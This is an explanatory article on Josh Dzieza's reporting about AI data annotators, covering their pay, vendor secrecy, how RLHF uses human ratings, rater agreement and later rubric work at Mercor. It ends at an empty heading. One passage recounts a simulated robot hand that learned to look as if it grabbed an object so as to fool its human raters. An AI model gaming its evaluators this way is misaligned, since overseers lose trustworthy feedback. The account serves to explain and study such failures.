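# Josh Dzieza's "AI Is a Lot of Work" and The Verge's reporting on the people who train AI

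## The 2023 investigation: how it was reported and what it found

Data annotation is sorting, tagging, writing or rating data used to train an AI system. An annotator might draw a box round every pedestrian in a street video, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Most annotators, also called data workers, are contractors. They get their tasks from data vendors, companies that organise the workers and sell the data they produce to AI developers. The AI supply chain is the line of workers, vendors and developers through which the data reaches a finished product.

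On 20 June 2023, the technology news site The Verge and New York magazine jointly published a long investigation of this workforce by Josh Dzieza, The Verge's investigations editor. Dzieza has also written features for The Verge on Amazon's marketplace, a failed Foxconn factory in Wisconsin and food delivery workers. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) describes who annotators are, what they earn and how little they know about the systems they help build. New York put the piece on the cover of its June 19 to July 2 issue. The piece is also titled "Inside the AI Factory", so citations can make it look like two articles. It was later a finalist for technology reporting in the Online Journalism Awards.

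### The annotation business in 2023

Dzieza starts the history in 2007, when the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li suspected that image-recognition programs needed millions of labelled pictures instead of tens of thousands. Her undergraduates would have taken decades to label that many, so thousands of people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, did it instead. The resulting dataset, ImageNet, set off a decade of progress. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, define annotation as giving meaning to data with labels that are usually fixed in advance. That definition fits ImageNet better than it fits chatbots, whose trainers also write example answers from scratch.

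By 2023 vendors operated in several ways. CloudFactory, based in Kenya and Nepal, ran offices that resembled call centres. Mechanical Turk and Clickworker let anyone sign up and take tasks. Scale AI fell between the two. Anyone could register, but workers had to pass exams and training courses, and the company monitored their performance. Other firms paid annotators a salary. Wang and colleagues interviewed 25 annotators in India, where such firms are common, and found that salaried work was still insecure. Contracts lasted 12 to 18 months on average, and managers raised the daily target as soon as people could meet it.

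Scale is the company at the centre of Dzieza's article. Alexandr Wang co-founded it in 2016, aged 19, and its early customers were developers of self-driving cars, who had far too few people to label their footage. Scale first used outsourcing agencies to do the work. *How Alexandr Wang Turned An Army Of Clickworkers*, a Forbes profile (Cai, 2023), reports that this cut Scale's gross margin from about 65 per cent in early 2018 to nearly 30 per cent by the end of that year. Scale restored the margin by using Remotasks, a website it had created in 2017 to give tasks to workers directly. It opened more than a dozen training facilities in Southeast Asia and Africa, and by mid-2019 the margin had risen to 69 per cent. When Cai wrote in April 2023, about 240,000 people worked through Remotasks, and Scale put its revenue for the previous year at $250 million.

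Surge AI, a younger rival, was founded by Edwin Chen, who had worked on AI at Google, Facebook and Twitter and decided that crowdsourced labels were not good enough. Surge once relabelled a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had sorted by emotion without any context. It judged 30 per cent of the original labels wrong, including "love" for a sarcastic post about cold McDonald's food. Chen told Dzieza that Surge had 100,000 annotators. Its customers included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic.

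### How Dzieza reported it

Over six months, Dzieza spoke with more than two dozen annotators around the world, as well as former Scale employees, engineers, vendors' executives and academic researchers. Most of the annotators asked for pseudonyms because they feared losing their accounts. In *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans*, an NPR interview from the same month, the host of All Things Considered went further, saying that nobody Dzieza spoke with would use a real name. Much of the story follows two Kenyans. "Joe", a 30-year-old graduate in Nairobi, labelled driving footage and then ran training courses for Remotasks. "Victor" began working for Remotasks while at university in Nairobi.

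Dzieza also signed up for Remotasks himself. He had to take an unpaid course before doing any paid tasks. The course, titled "GFD Chunking", was about labelling clothes in social-media photos. The rule seemed simple, which was to label real items that real people can wear. One test image showed a magazine containing photographs of women in dresses. Dzieza decided that the dresses didn't count, because nobody can wear a photograph, but they did. A blouse reflected in a mirror also counted as clothing. By the time he reached the paid work, the instructions filled 43 printed pages. They told workers to label shoes, leggings and costumes, but not flippers, tights or armour.

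The manual is long because a model receives only pixels, and a shirt and its reflection look the same to it. If annotators label the shirt and skip the reflection, the training data is inconsistent and the model learns badly. So an engineer sends the vendor a new rule, the next thousand images turn up another unclear case, and the manual grows. Milagros Miceli, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, told Dzieza that instructions were in disarray across the industry, partly for this reason. The rules have to get thousands of annotators to label things the same way, often using categories no person would choose.

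Dzieza earned about $1.50, but Remotasks banned his account and kept the money, presumably because he had used a VPN, software that disguises a user's location, to see what workers in other countries were seeing. In an interview for Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023), he said he had failed at annotation "pretty completely". A Venezuela-based reporter for MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) had tried annotation work a year earlier and earned 11 cents in two hours, including the time spent on a tutorial. Both reporters were beginners, so their results are better evidence of what newcomers have to get through before they earn much than of what a practised worker makes.

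Two dozen interviews is an ordinary number for this kind of research. The Google researchers' study in India drew on 25 annotators, plus 22 managers and engineers. Interviews on that scale can establish that a practice exists and how it works, but they cannot give an average wage or the share of workers with a particular complaint. Dzieza does not explain how he found his interviewees, though he does warn that his pay range for Surge comes from only a handful of Chen's 100,000 workers. Because he uses pseudonyms, other reporters cannot go back to Joe or Victor to check their accounts.

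Independent reporting supports some of this account. MIT Technology Review had already described Remotasks' boot camps in Nairobi, its pay cuts and its sudden programme changes, and some of its sources gave their names. One was Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia who worked for a different vendor, Appen. She kept a browser alarm on loud while she slept so she wouldn't miss tasks. Victor, who worked on a different platform and another continent, also interrupted his sleep, waking about every three hours to check his queue.

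### What the work paid

Remotasks mostly paid a fixed sum per completed task, however long the task took. A task could pay a few cents or several dollars and last seconds or hours. The hourly figures below are therefore estimates, mostly from workers and job listings. All come from Dzieza's article except the first, which is the roughly $10 Joe earned divided by the eight hours he spent on a few seconds of driving footage.

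| Workers | Period | US dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Joe, labelling driving footage in Nairobi | Before his move to Remotasks in 2019 | About 1.25 |
| Kenyan annotators on Remotasks | When the platform first came to Kenya | About 5 to 10 |
| Kenyan annotators on Remotasks | Start of 2023 | 1 to 3 |
| US annotators on Remotasks | 2023 | 10 to 25, more for some experts |
| Surge annotators, most of them in the US | 2023 | 15 to 30 |
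| Some specialist annotation | 2023 | 50 or more |

Joe's figure fits the $1.20 an hour that Dzieza gives elsewhere for Joe's time at CloudFactory. Kenyan workers were enthusiastic about Remotasks at first because it paid several times what Joe had been making, and angry later because within a few years its lowest pay was below his old wage. Even from the lowest early figure, $5, to the highest late one, $3, pay fell by 40 per cent. The size of the fall is rough, though, because these figures are recollections of different tasks.

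Former Scale employees gave Dzieza a partial explanation, saying that pay moved somewhat like ride-hailing fares, depending on how many annotators were available and how quickly the customer wanted the data. Scale's spokesperson said that its economists also weighed skills and the regional cost of living. Joe's boot camps took in 50 recruits every two weeks, and although more than half usually dropped out, hundreds graduated. If the former employees are right, each new class would have slightly lowered pay for the classes before it, though Dzieza does not draw that connection himself.

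Geography made the largest difference to pay. Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington’s AI whisperer* (2023) compared expert contracts on Scale's website, at around $40 an hour, with perhaps $1 for someone in Venezuela labelling data for self-driving cars. Part of that gap comes from differences between the jobs. Scale's listings of May 2023 offered $45 an hour for teaching a model law and $25 for poetry, which is different work from drawing boxes round motorcycles. But people in Kenya did chatbot work too. Victor was probably helping to train ChatGPT there for about $3 an hour, while "Anna", in Texas, made about $14 an hour plus bonuses for rating answers from Google DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. Dzieza infers the ChatGPT link from instructions nearly identical to OpenAI's.

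Customers paid about $1 for a basic judgement of which of two answers was better, according to people in the industry, and an expert's rating could cost $50 or more. One engineer paid $15 for a funny limerick about a goldfish. Dzieza does not report how many judgements a worker makes in an hour, so readers cannot calculate the vendor's share from these prices.

An hourly rate that covers only paid tasks also leaves out the time annotators spend on training, looking for work and checking for new tasks at night. Annotators told Dzieza they could spend hours on instructions and unpaid training, do a dozen tasks, and then see the project end. The queue might then stay empty for days. Victor once worked 36 hours without a break, labelling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds, because he didn't know when the next job would come.

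Fairwork (2023), a research project based at Oxford and Berlin that scores digital labour platforms, surveyed 250 workers on five platforms for very short tasks, including Remotasks. They worked an average of 23 and a half hours a week, of which 6 hours and 18 minutes were unpaid, mostly spent looking for work and taking qualifying tests. They earned an average of $50.30 a week, or $2.15 for each hour on the platform. Counting only paid hours raises the rate by over a third, to $2.92. The respondents lived in 51 countries with very different prices, and Fairwork did not design the survey to be representative, so it supports Dzieza's account of unpaid time better than any particular wage figure.

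Workers complained to Dzieza most often about how unpredictable the work was, more than about the pay rates. Remotasks could provide enough work for a full-time job for long stretches, then stop without notice. Fairwork gave Scale and Remotasks one point out of ten, for measures against precarity and overwork, because a team there suggested new jobs to workers based on their profiles. But this matching doesn't help in weeks when there are no tasks. Those gaps occur because developers order a huge amount of data before launching a model, then smaller updates afterwards, and later perhaps need only a dozen specialists. Sonam Jindal of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, told Dzieza that workers bore the cost of these swings.

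### Code names and separate brands

Joe had trained hundreds of people for Remotasks but did not know that Scale owned it until Dzieza told him. Victor did not know either. Neither company's website mentioned the other, although MIT Technology Review had written about the connection in 2022 and Forbes had in April 2023.

The separate brand was one of several things that obscured the work. Projects had names like Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst, which didn't indicate their purpose. Vendors repeatedly warned annotators not to discuss the work, even with friends or colleagues. The tasks were also so small that annotators often had little to disclose. Someone who uploads photographs of himself grinning into a webcam, then wearing a motorcycle helmet, can't tell what the pictures are for. Surge's recruits came in through plain websites such as Taskup.ai and DataAnnotation.tech. Dzieza concluded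 that Surge appeared to own them, and Chen would neither confirm nor deny it.

Scale and Surge both said their clients demanded confidentiality. A list of what a company wants annotated shows what it is building and how it trains its models, and a workforce of thousands is bound to leak, so keeping each worker ignorant is an easy precaution. Early Scale employees told Cai that the separate Remotasks brand was meant to make Scale's strategy less obvious to competitors and to shield the company from scrutiny. Client confidentiality explains the code names well, but it is harder to see why it would require hiding the vendor's identity from workers. On that point the former employees' explanation seems more plausible, though they are anonymous and both explanations could be true.

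The precautions did not always hide the client's identity. Instructions sometimes mentioned a brand, and several annotators learned whom they were working for by asking the chatbot for its company's terms of service. One worker, who was labelling the emotions of people phoning Domino's to order pizza and earning "a couple of bucks a week", searched online and found a 25-year-old billionaire at the top of the chain. "Lewis", who made around $30 an hour through Taskup.ai and liked the work, wanted to know what happened to his output because he thought that knowing might help him make a career of it.

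Secrecy also limited what Dzieza could find out. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic did not comment on how many annotators contributed to their models, where they lived or what they earned. No detailed count of the workforce existed. Dzieza's figure of "millions" came from people in the industry and from a Google Research paper that gave it as an order of magnitude.

### Why annotation is "never really finished"

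Dzieza argues that annotation is "never really finished", because machine-learning systems are brittle. They tend to fail when they encounter something poorly represented in their training data, which engineers call an edge case. His example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018. Uber had programmed it to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, but it could not interpret a person walking a bicycle across the road. People have to label these new cases, and a system will encounter more of them as it is used in more places. Dzieza found that engineers often saw annotation instead as a chore at the start of a project, with no need for annotators once the developer had bought the labels and trained the model.

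Dzieza also argues from the industry's history that automating one kind of annotation has tended to create demand for a harder kind. Once programs could tell cats from dogs, companies began using the same technology to build self-driving cars, which required people to mark every object in every frame. He compares this with the typewriter, which ended the drudgery of handwriting but produced so much correspondence that offices filled with typists.

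This claim had reasonable support in 2023. Dzieza said in the All Things Considered interview that he had come across a huge number of tasks, in online shopping and social media for instance, that he had assumed were automated but people were still doing. That is good evidence that the work had not already gone. The claim that it never will is a forecast, however, and depends on models staying brittle in ways that only new human data can fix. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the need for data to fall as AI improved.

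The thesis may hold for the industry without holding for any particular annotator, as Joe's case shows. Late in 2022 his students began telling him that their queues were often empty. Then he received an email saying that the boot camps in Kenya were closing, more than a year before Remotasks left the country altogether in 2024. Online acquaintances told him that tasks were going to Nepal, India and the Philippines. A vendor with no local infrastructure can move that quickly, and Scale had done something similar in Venezuela. MIT Technology Review had reported that Scale ran a recruiting drive there from 2019, launched a special programme that promised minimum hourly wages, and closed the programme in April 2021.

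Joe rented an office in Nairobi and looked for his own contracts. He found some, including work on construction blueprints and insect-damaged fruit, but some weeks there was nothing to do, and when Dzieza last reported on him he had gone from two full-time employees to one. Other Kenyans used rented proxy servers and fake identity documents to get tasks that had moved to other countries. Victor was earning double the Kenyan rate by appearing to work from Malaysia. Another man ran several accounts in several countries and used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes. When Dzieza spoke to him, he was using it to rate another chatbot's answers, although the customer had paid for human ratings.

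## How human ratings train a chatbot, and how well the article explained it

Companies pay people to rate chatbot answers so they can use the ratings to train the chatbot, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The ratings train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to produce those answers. Dzieza explains the method through Anna, the annotator in Texas. She had answered a generic listing for online work, passed an exam on Remotasks and joined a Slack room of 1,500 people working on a project called Dolphin, which she later discovered was DeepMind's Sparrow. Her job was to talk to it all day, and she kept a notebook of topics for when she ran out.

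### From Anna's choices to a trained model

RLHF usually begins with example answers. Contractors write questions and good replies, including polite refusals to help with crimes, and the developer trains the model to imitate the replies. Contractors then compare the model's answers, which was Anna's part. Each time she wrote a prompt, Sparrow gave two answers, and she picked the better one and explained why. Sometimes both were bad, and the project encouraged her to write a better answer herself, which she did about half the time.

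The developer uses these choices to train the second model, called the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Nobody tells it what score an answer deserves. Training adjusts the scores until they predict which answers people picked. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is:

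P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the gap between them matters. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.31 if Anna picks A and 1.31 if she picks B, so a less likely choice changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answered at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

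In the last step the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers, which is what makes the method affordable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, needed at most 60,000 human judgements for a reward model that then scored two million attempts. Developers usually subtract a penalty if the chatbot drifts too far from its earlier way of writing:

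Reward = r(A) − β log(p_new(A) / p_old(A))

The two p terms are the probabilities that the new and old versions of the chatbot assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from a model rewarded for cheerful writing, it produced gibberish full of repeated upbeat words.

DeepMind's procedure was more elaborate than Dzieza's sketch. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had raters choose among up to four answers. They also asked raters to provoke Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, such as the one against giving financial advice. They trained another reward model to predict violations and used both models' scores to train Sparrow. Versions trained only on preferences became much more popular with raters but broke the rules more often.

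### What a comparison costs

At about $1 for a basic preference, Anna would have to complete 14 comparisons an hour, or one every four minutes and 17 seconds, to cover her $14 hourly wage before bonuses. The vendor's other costs and profit would have to come from any additional comparisons. At 28 an hour, her wage would be half of what the customer paid. Four minutes seems a plausible time for writing a prompt, reading two answers and explaining a choice, so the $1 price doesn't by itself show a large markup.

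Simpler judgements are much quicker. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare a pair of video clips, each a second or two long. The researchers estimated that 5,000 such labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each.

Expertise raises the price. A $50 expert rating would pay for just over an hour of work by the $45-an-hour law trainer in Scale's listings. Specialised written examples could cost hundreds of dollars. One engineer told Dzieza about paying up to $300 for a Socratic dialogue, though writing a dialogue takes far longer than choosing between two. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. At Dzieza's prices, a set of that size would cost about $65,000 with basic ratings and over $3 million with expert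 ones.

### Approval and truth

Dzieza's most important technical claim is that RLHF rewards answers that raters approve of, even though those answers may be false. The formula supports him, since its only evidence is the raters' choices. If raters prefer a confident mistake, its score goes up. What they approve of also depends on their instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers put helpfulness first during training, but told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because these were what the researchers really cared about.

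Two details of his explanation are less accurate. He writes that the model isn't learning to check answers against external sources, but Sparrow did something close to this. It could search Google and show raters a passage from the results, and raters judged whether the passage supported the answer. When Sparrow gave evidence, they found its answers plausible and supported 78 per cent of the time. Glaese and colleagues caution that a supported answer can still be false, because raters did not have to check anything beyond the passage. Some of them therefore fact-checked 100 Sparrow conversations and judged about 80 per cent of the answers true or mostly true. The questions were ordinary, and they admit that it was not hard to get Sparrow to make mistakes.

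Dzieza also describes the finished chatbot as a machine that mimics human writing, adjusted to favour the contractors' examples. That fits the first step of RLHF better than the last. Stiennon and colleagues trained one model only to imitate people's summaries of their own Reddit posts, and raters preferred its summaries to the originals 43 per cent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model a tenth of the size, trained on ratings as well, 61 per cent of the time. Part of the smaller model's advantage came from writing longer summaries, but training on ratings can clearly make a model's writing better than the examples it first imitated.

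### The robot hand and the 60 per cent

Dzieza shows how approval can go wrong with the example of a virtual robot hand from an early OpenAI and DeepMind project. The hand was meant to grab an object, but learned to place itself between the object and the raters so that it only appeared to grab it. The story is true. It comes from OpenAI's post announcing the research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), rather than Christiano and colleagues' paper on the project, which covers Atari games and simulated robots doing things like backflips. Dzieza leaves out that the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the raters judge depth. Paying the raters more would not have solved it, because they lacked the information they needed.

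The paper describes a related failure in a program that played Pong. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the program changes, which helps explain why one batch of ratings is rarely enough.

Dzieza misdescribes the 60 per cent figure when he writes that OpenAI researchers working on summaries "agreed only 60 percent of the time that a summary was good". Ziegler and colleagues were choosing the best of four samples, and two people choosing at random would agree only 25 per cent of the time. Dzieza's wording makes their agreement sound little better than chance. They did consider it low, however, and he quotes them correctly on the lack of an unambiguous right answer, so his broader point about subjectivity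 holds.

He also missed that Scale AI supplied the labels for that study, which connects it to his main subject. Scale AI's annotators agreed with the authors much less often than the authors agreed with one another. The last column below rescales each figure so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which allows a rough comparison with the follow-up study a year later.

| Study and pair | Options | Chance | Agreement | Rescaled |
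|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, two authors | 4 | 25% | 61% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, author and annotator | 4 | 25% | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, two researchers | 2 | 50% | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, researcher and annotator | 2 | 50% | 77% | 0.54 |

All four rows concern summaries of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues' main text gives 46 per cent as the rate of agreement between researchers and annotators, but their appendix gives it as the rate between pairs of annotators, and the table follows the appendix. Whichever is correct, the researchers' agreement with each other barely changed between the two studies, while the annotators' agreement with the researchers improved a great deal.

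Agreement has varied at other companies too. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) report 63 per cent agreement among annotators at Anthropic. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead says the poor agreement at Anthropic was between its researchers and crowdworkers, and adds that agreement was not a reliable guide to the quality of a conversation.

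### Whether working conditions affect the model

Ziegler and colleagues' study shows how annotators' habits can shape a model. Their summariser copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time from Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time from news articles, yet Scale's annotators preferred its work to human-written summaries by 96 to 4 and 84 to 16. The instructions penalised inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. The researchers suspected that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The shortcut favoured accuracy, but it also taught the model to copy. Piece rates like those on Remotasks reward this sort of speed.

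For the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues paid annotators by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. They also paid for training, answered questions in a shared chat room and held office hours. Scale was again one of the suppliers. The table shows the improvement that followed, but the researchers also dismissed the weakest annotators and changed how they collected the data, so the improvement can't be attributed to better conditions alone.

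Experiments that vary the instructions separate the causes better. Glaese and colleagues had raters judge the same conversations against specific rules and against a general rule forbidding harmful statements. Agreement between raters was 0.53 with the specific rules and 0.37 with the general one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested instructions and pay together. They randomly divided 307 people into six groups, and everyone labelled the same 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or not to wheelchair users. Some received clear rules covering steps, kerbs and handrails, some received incomplete rules, and the rest received only a general standard. Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen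 answers were correct.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clear rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Bonus available | 80.1% |
| No bonus | 78.2% |
| Clear rules and bonus | 86.7% |

The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people with clear rules. It also slowed everyone down, from an average of 2.47 seconds an image to 3.14. Clear rules had a large effect, but part of it comes from the design, because the researchers used those same rules to decide which answers were correct. Someone with the general standard had no way of knowing that a ramp needed a handrail to count. Because the payment was a bonus for accuracy, the experiment can't show what a higher basic wage would do. It supports Dzieza's account of confusing instructions more strongly than it supports any claim that low pay makes bad data. The rules that worked were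 also only a few sentences long, while Remotasks' ran to 43 pages.

Bad conditions can also lead workers to stop doing the task themselves. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a commentary on Dzieza's article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the economics of annotation push people to cut corners or drop out. One Kenyan annotator used ChatGPT to rate another chatbot on seven criteria, and so sold ChatGPT's preferences as a person's. Dzieza does not estimate how common this was.

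Protecting workers can also limit how well a chatbot learns its rules. Glaese and colleagues let raters skip distressing tasks without penalty and limited how much data they collected on sensitive topics. Their chatbot, Sparrow, did worse on rules with less data, including those against stereotypes and insults, and the researchers thought the limits were partly responsible.

### Quality checks and AI feedback

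Vendors check annotators' work before passing it on. For Ziegler and colleagues, Scale had trusted annotators answer a set of questions, kept the questions on which several agreed, and mixed them in with the real tasks. It then removed freelancers who did badly on those questions. Random mistakes that get through may do little harm. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. They also found that taking the majority answer of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

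Shared mistakes are harder to remove. If most annotators take the same shortcut, a majority vote will confirm it, and a test built from questions they agree on may do the same. Scale's checks did not stop the copying, and Ziegler and colleagues often discovered drops in quality only after a training run had finished. High marks also do not prove that a person did the work, since the Kenyan annotator said his were good because of ChatGPT.

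Developers can also replace some human ratings with AI ratings. By 2023 Anthropic and Meta had used AI to reduce the human annotation they needed. This avoids the problem of hurried or underpaid raters, but AI judges introduce errors of their own. Dzieza cites research suggesting that models trained on GPT-4's output may copy its authoritative style while being less accurate. Developers can test an AI judge for such faults, but they have no reason to do so if they unknowingly buy AI ratings as human data.

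### Answers that are hard to check

Even careful, well-paid raters can approve a wrong answer if they can't tell it is wrong. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge. Dzieza's example is the launch of Google's chatbot Bard, when the company's publicity included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Bad output used to look like gibberish, he writes, but as models improve, raters need more expertise to spot the errors.

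One response is to give raters better evidence, as DeepMind did with Sparrow's search results. Surge and Anthropic instead had annotators answer questions about a long text with help from an unreliable AI assistant, hoping they would learn where the assistant was weak and reason their way to the right answer. Other researchers have proposed having two AIs argue opposing sides while a person decides which is correct. In a 2023 talk that Dzieza quotes, the OpenAI researcher John Schulman said that good practical versions of these ideas did not yet exist but were becoming necessary because annotators were struggling to keep up with the models.

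## Will the work last? Later reporting on professionals who train AI

Early in 2023, two chief executives disagreed in public about how long AI developers would need people like Anna. Alexandr Wang of Scale predicted that developers would soon spend as many billions of dollars on human data as on computing power. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the need for data would fall as AI improved. Both had a financial interest in the question, since Scale sold this data and OpenAI bought it. Dzieza's view was closer to Wang's, as he had argued that annotation is never really finished.

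Dzieza returned to the question in two later articles. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, December 2025), written with his Verge colleague Hayden Field, is mainly about the companies that sell training data. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, March 2026), another collaboration with New York magazine, is about the lawyers, screenwriters and scientists who produce that data.

### Rubrics and practice environments

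By early 2025, people in the industry worried that progress was levelling off. Chatbots trained on human ratings were still too unreliable for much professional work, and hiring experts as raters often just made the answers sound more expert.

Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had shown that a model could get much better at maths and coding by attempting many problems with checkable answers. No such test exists for a legal brief or a consultant's report, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics, each a list of criteria for grading the answer to one prompt.

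Dzieza and Field give an example from a medical benchmark that OpenAI published. A user asks about an unresponsive neighbour. The model earns credit for each of 19 criteria it meets, including advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. If all the criteria counted equally, an answer that met 12 of them would score 0.63, and adding the missing advice about CPR would raise the score to 0.68. Training then works much as in RLHF, except that a rubric lists what an expert thinks a good answer needs, while a reward model gives only a score.

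People who write rubrics said that refining a single one could easily take ten hours or more. Developers order tens or hundreds of thousands of them for one training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about 500 people working full time for a year.

A rubric can also grade what a model does on a computer. Developers train models in simplified copies of software, such as an imitation of the delivery app DoorDash, where the models click and type by trial and error until they score well. The industry calls these copies reinforcement learning environments, or "gyms". Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals, has teams invent companies for these gyms. One team might write a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts for a fictional mining firm considering building data centres. Another team uses those documents to find "stumpers", requests the model gets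 wrong, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for them.

Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the developer Cohere, doubted that this would be enough. She told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning optimizes for a single score and works poorly when several conflicting values matter at once. A longer checklist doesn't remove that problem, since someone still has to decide how much each item counts.

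### The companies selling expertise

Investors and industry insiders estimated that AI developers spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025, most of it from about five companies. Dzieza and Field call the estimate rough and say there are no good statistics.

Mercor grew quickly on this spending. Brendan Foody and two friends founded it in 2023, when they were 19, to match overseas engineers with technology companies. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. When the engineers complained about missing pay, Foody decided to sell directly to AI developers. By late 2025, investors valued Mercor at $10 billion.

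Scale lost customers after Meta bought 49 per cent of the company in June 2025 and hired Wang away. Meta's rivals left because they no longer trusted Scale to be neutral. Demand tripled overnight at Handshake, a careers site for students that had just started selling training data. Some of Scale's customers later came back, and Scale said its data business had grown every month since the deal.

Appen fell harder. Five customers provided 80 per cent of its revenue, and its market value dropped from over $4.3 billion in 2020 to under $130 million. A vendor can collapse while the industry grows, which is one reason to be careful about predicting the future of the work from one company's results.

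### Working for Mercor

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, most of them under pseudonyms. "Katya" had moved from journalism to content marketing, then found that AI had automated much of that work too. She did an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin, and Mercor hired her to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. She liked the work, the pay was good, and she was counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

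Mercor offered her a second project at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. Tasks arrived irregularly, and workers dropped whatever they were doing to grab them before they ran out. Her third project was like the first, but she also had to stump the model, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of rising demands, shorter deadlines and falling pay.

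Mercor tracked working time with a program called Insightful, which recorded activity to the second and could deduct time it classed as unproductive. "Chris", who had lost television work to ChatGPT, turned the program off while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when a task overran. Someone paid for three and a half hours of a five-hour task earns 30 per cent less per hour than the stated rate.

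The monitoring was also supposed to stop workers from using AI, but it didn't stop a retail expert whose time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She switched Insightful off and asked chatbots to help write her stumpers. This is only one person's account, but it is stronger evidence that time pressure can damage the data than anything in the 2023 article.

The clearest pay cut came in November 2025. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor announced that the project was ending. It then invited them to a project called Nova, which was the same job at $16:

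(21 − 16) / 21 = 0.238, or about 24 per cent

That is $200 less over a 40-hour week. Thousands of people received the invitation, and a supervisor discussed the $16 rate in a Slack message that Dzieza quotes, so the evidence for the cut doesn't rest on one person's memory. Mercor wasn't the only company to cut rates. A trainer writing for The Spinoff, a New Zealand site, described a sudden drop from $40 an hour to $35.

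Others did well. Dzieza spoke to a playwright who was making $10,000 a month, and *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that Mercor contractors called the pay excellent. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’* reports that Mercor's website claimed average pay of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day. Mercor also says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If all three figures are right, the average person earns about $470 a week for five and a half hours of paid work. The figures are rounded and may not cover exactly the same period, but they suggest that most people did not earn a full-time income despite the high hourly rate.

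### Why the work stops and starts

The 2023 article attributed irregular work to the rush before a model's launch. *You Could Be Next* gives a more detailed explanation. Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry. The developer pays a vendor to recruit chemists, who work until they have produced enough data for a first batch. The vendor then pauses the project while the developer trains on the batch and checks whether the model improves.

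If it does, the developer may order more of a slightly different kind. The new instructions often make each task take longer, although the vendor has already quoted a price. Suppose the vendor budgeted five hours at $50 an hour, or $250 a task. If the task now takes six hours, the vendor must cover the extra $50, cut pay to about $42 an hour, or press people to finish in five. After the second batch, the project pauses again. The developer might then want only organic chemists, switch to biology, or move to a cheaper vendor.

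Vendors often get little warning of these changes, so they keep more people available than they need. This costs them almost nothing because contractors are not paid to wait. Confidentiality also means workers can't easily use experience on one project to get better terms on the next. Many of the people Dzieza interviewed said inexperienced managers made life at Mercor harder. Better managers would not have removed the pauses in work, however.

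### Does training carry over to new tasks?

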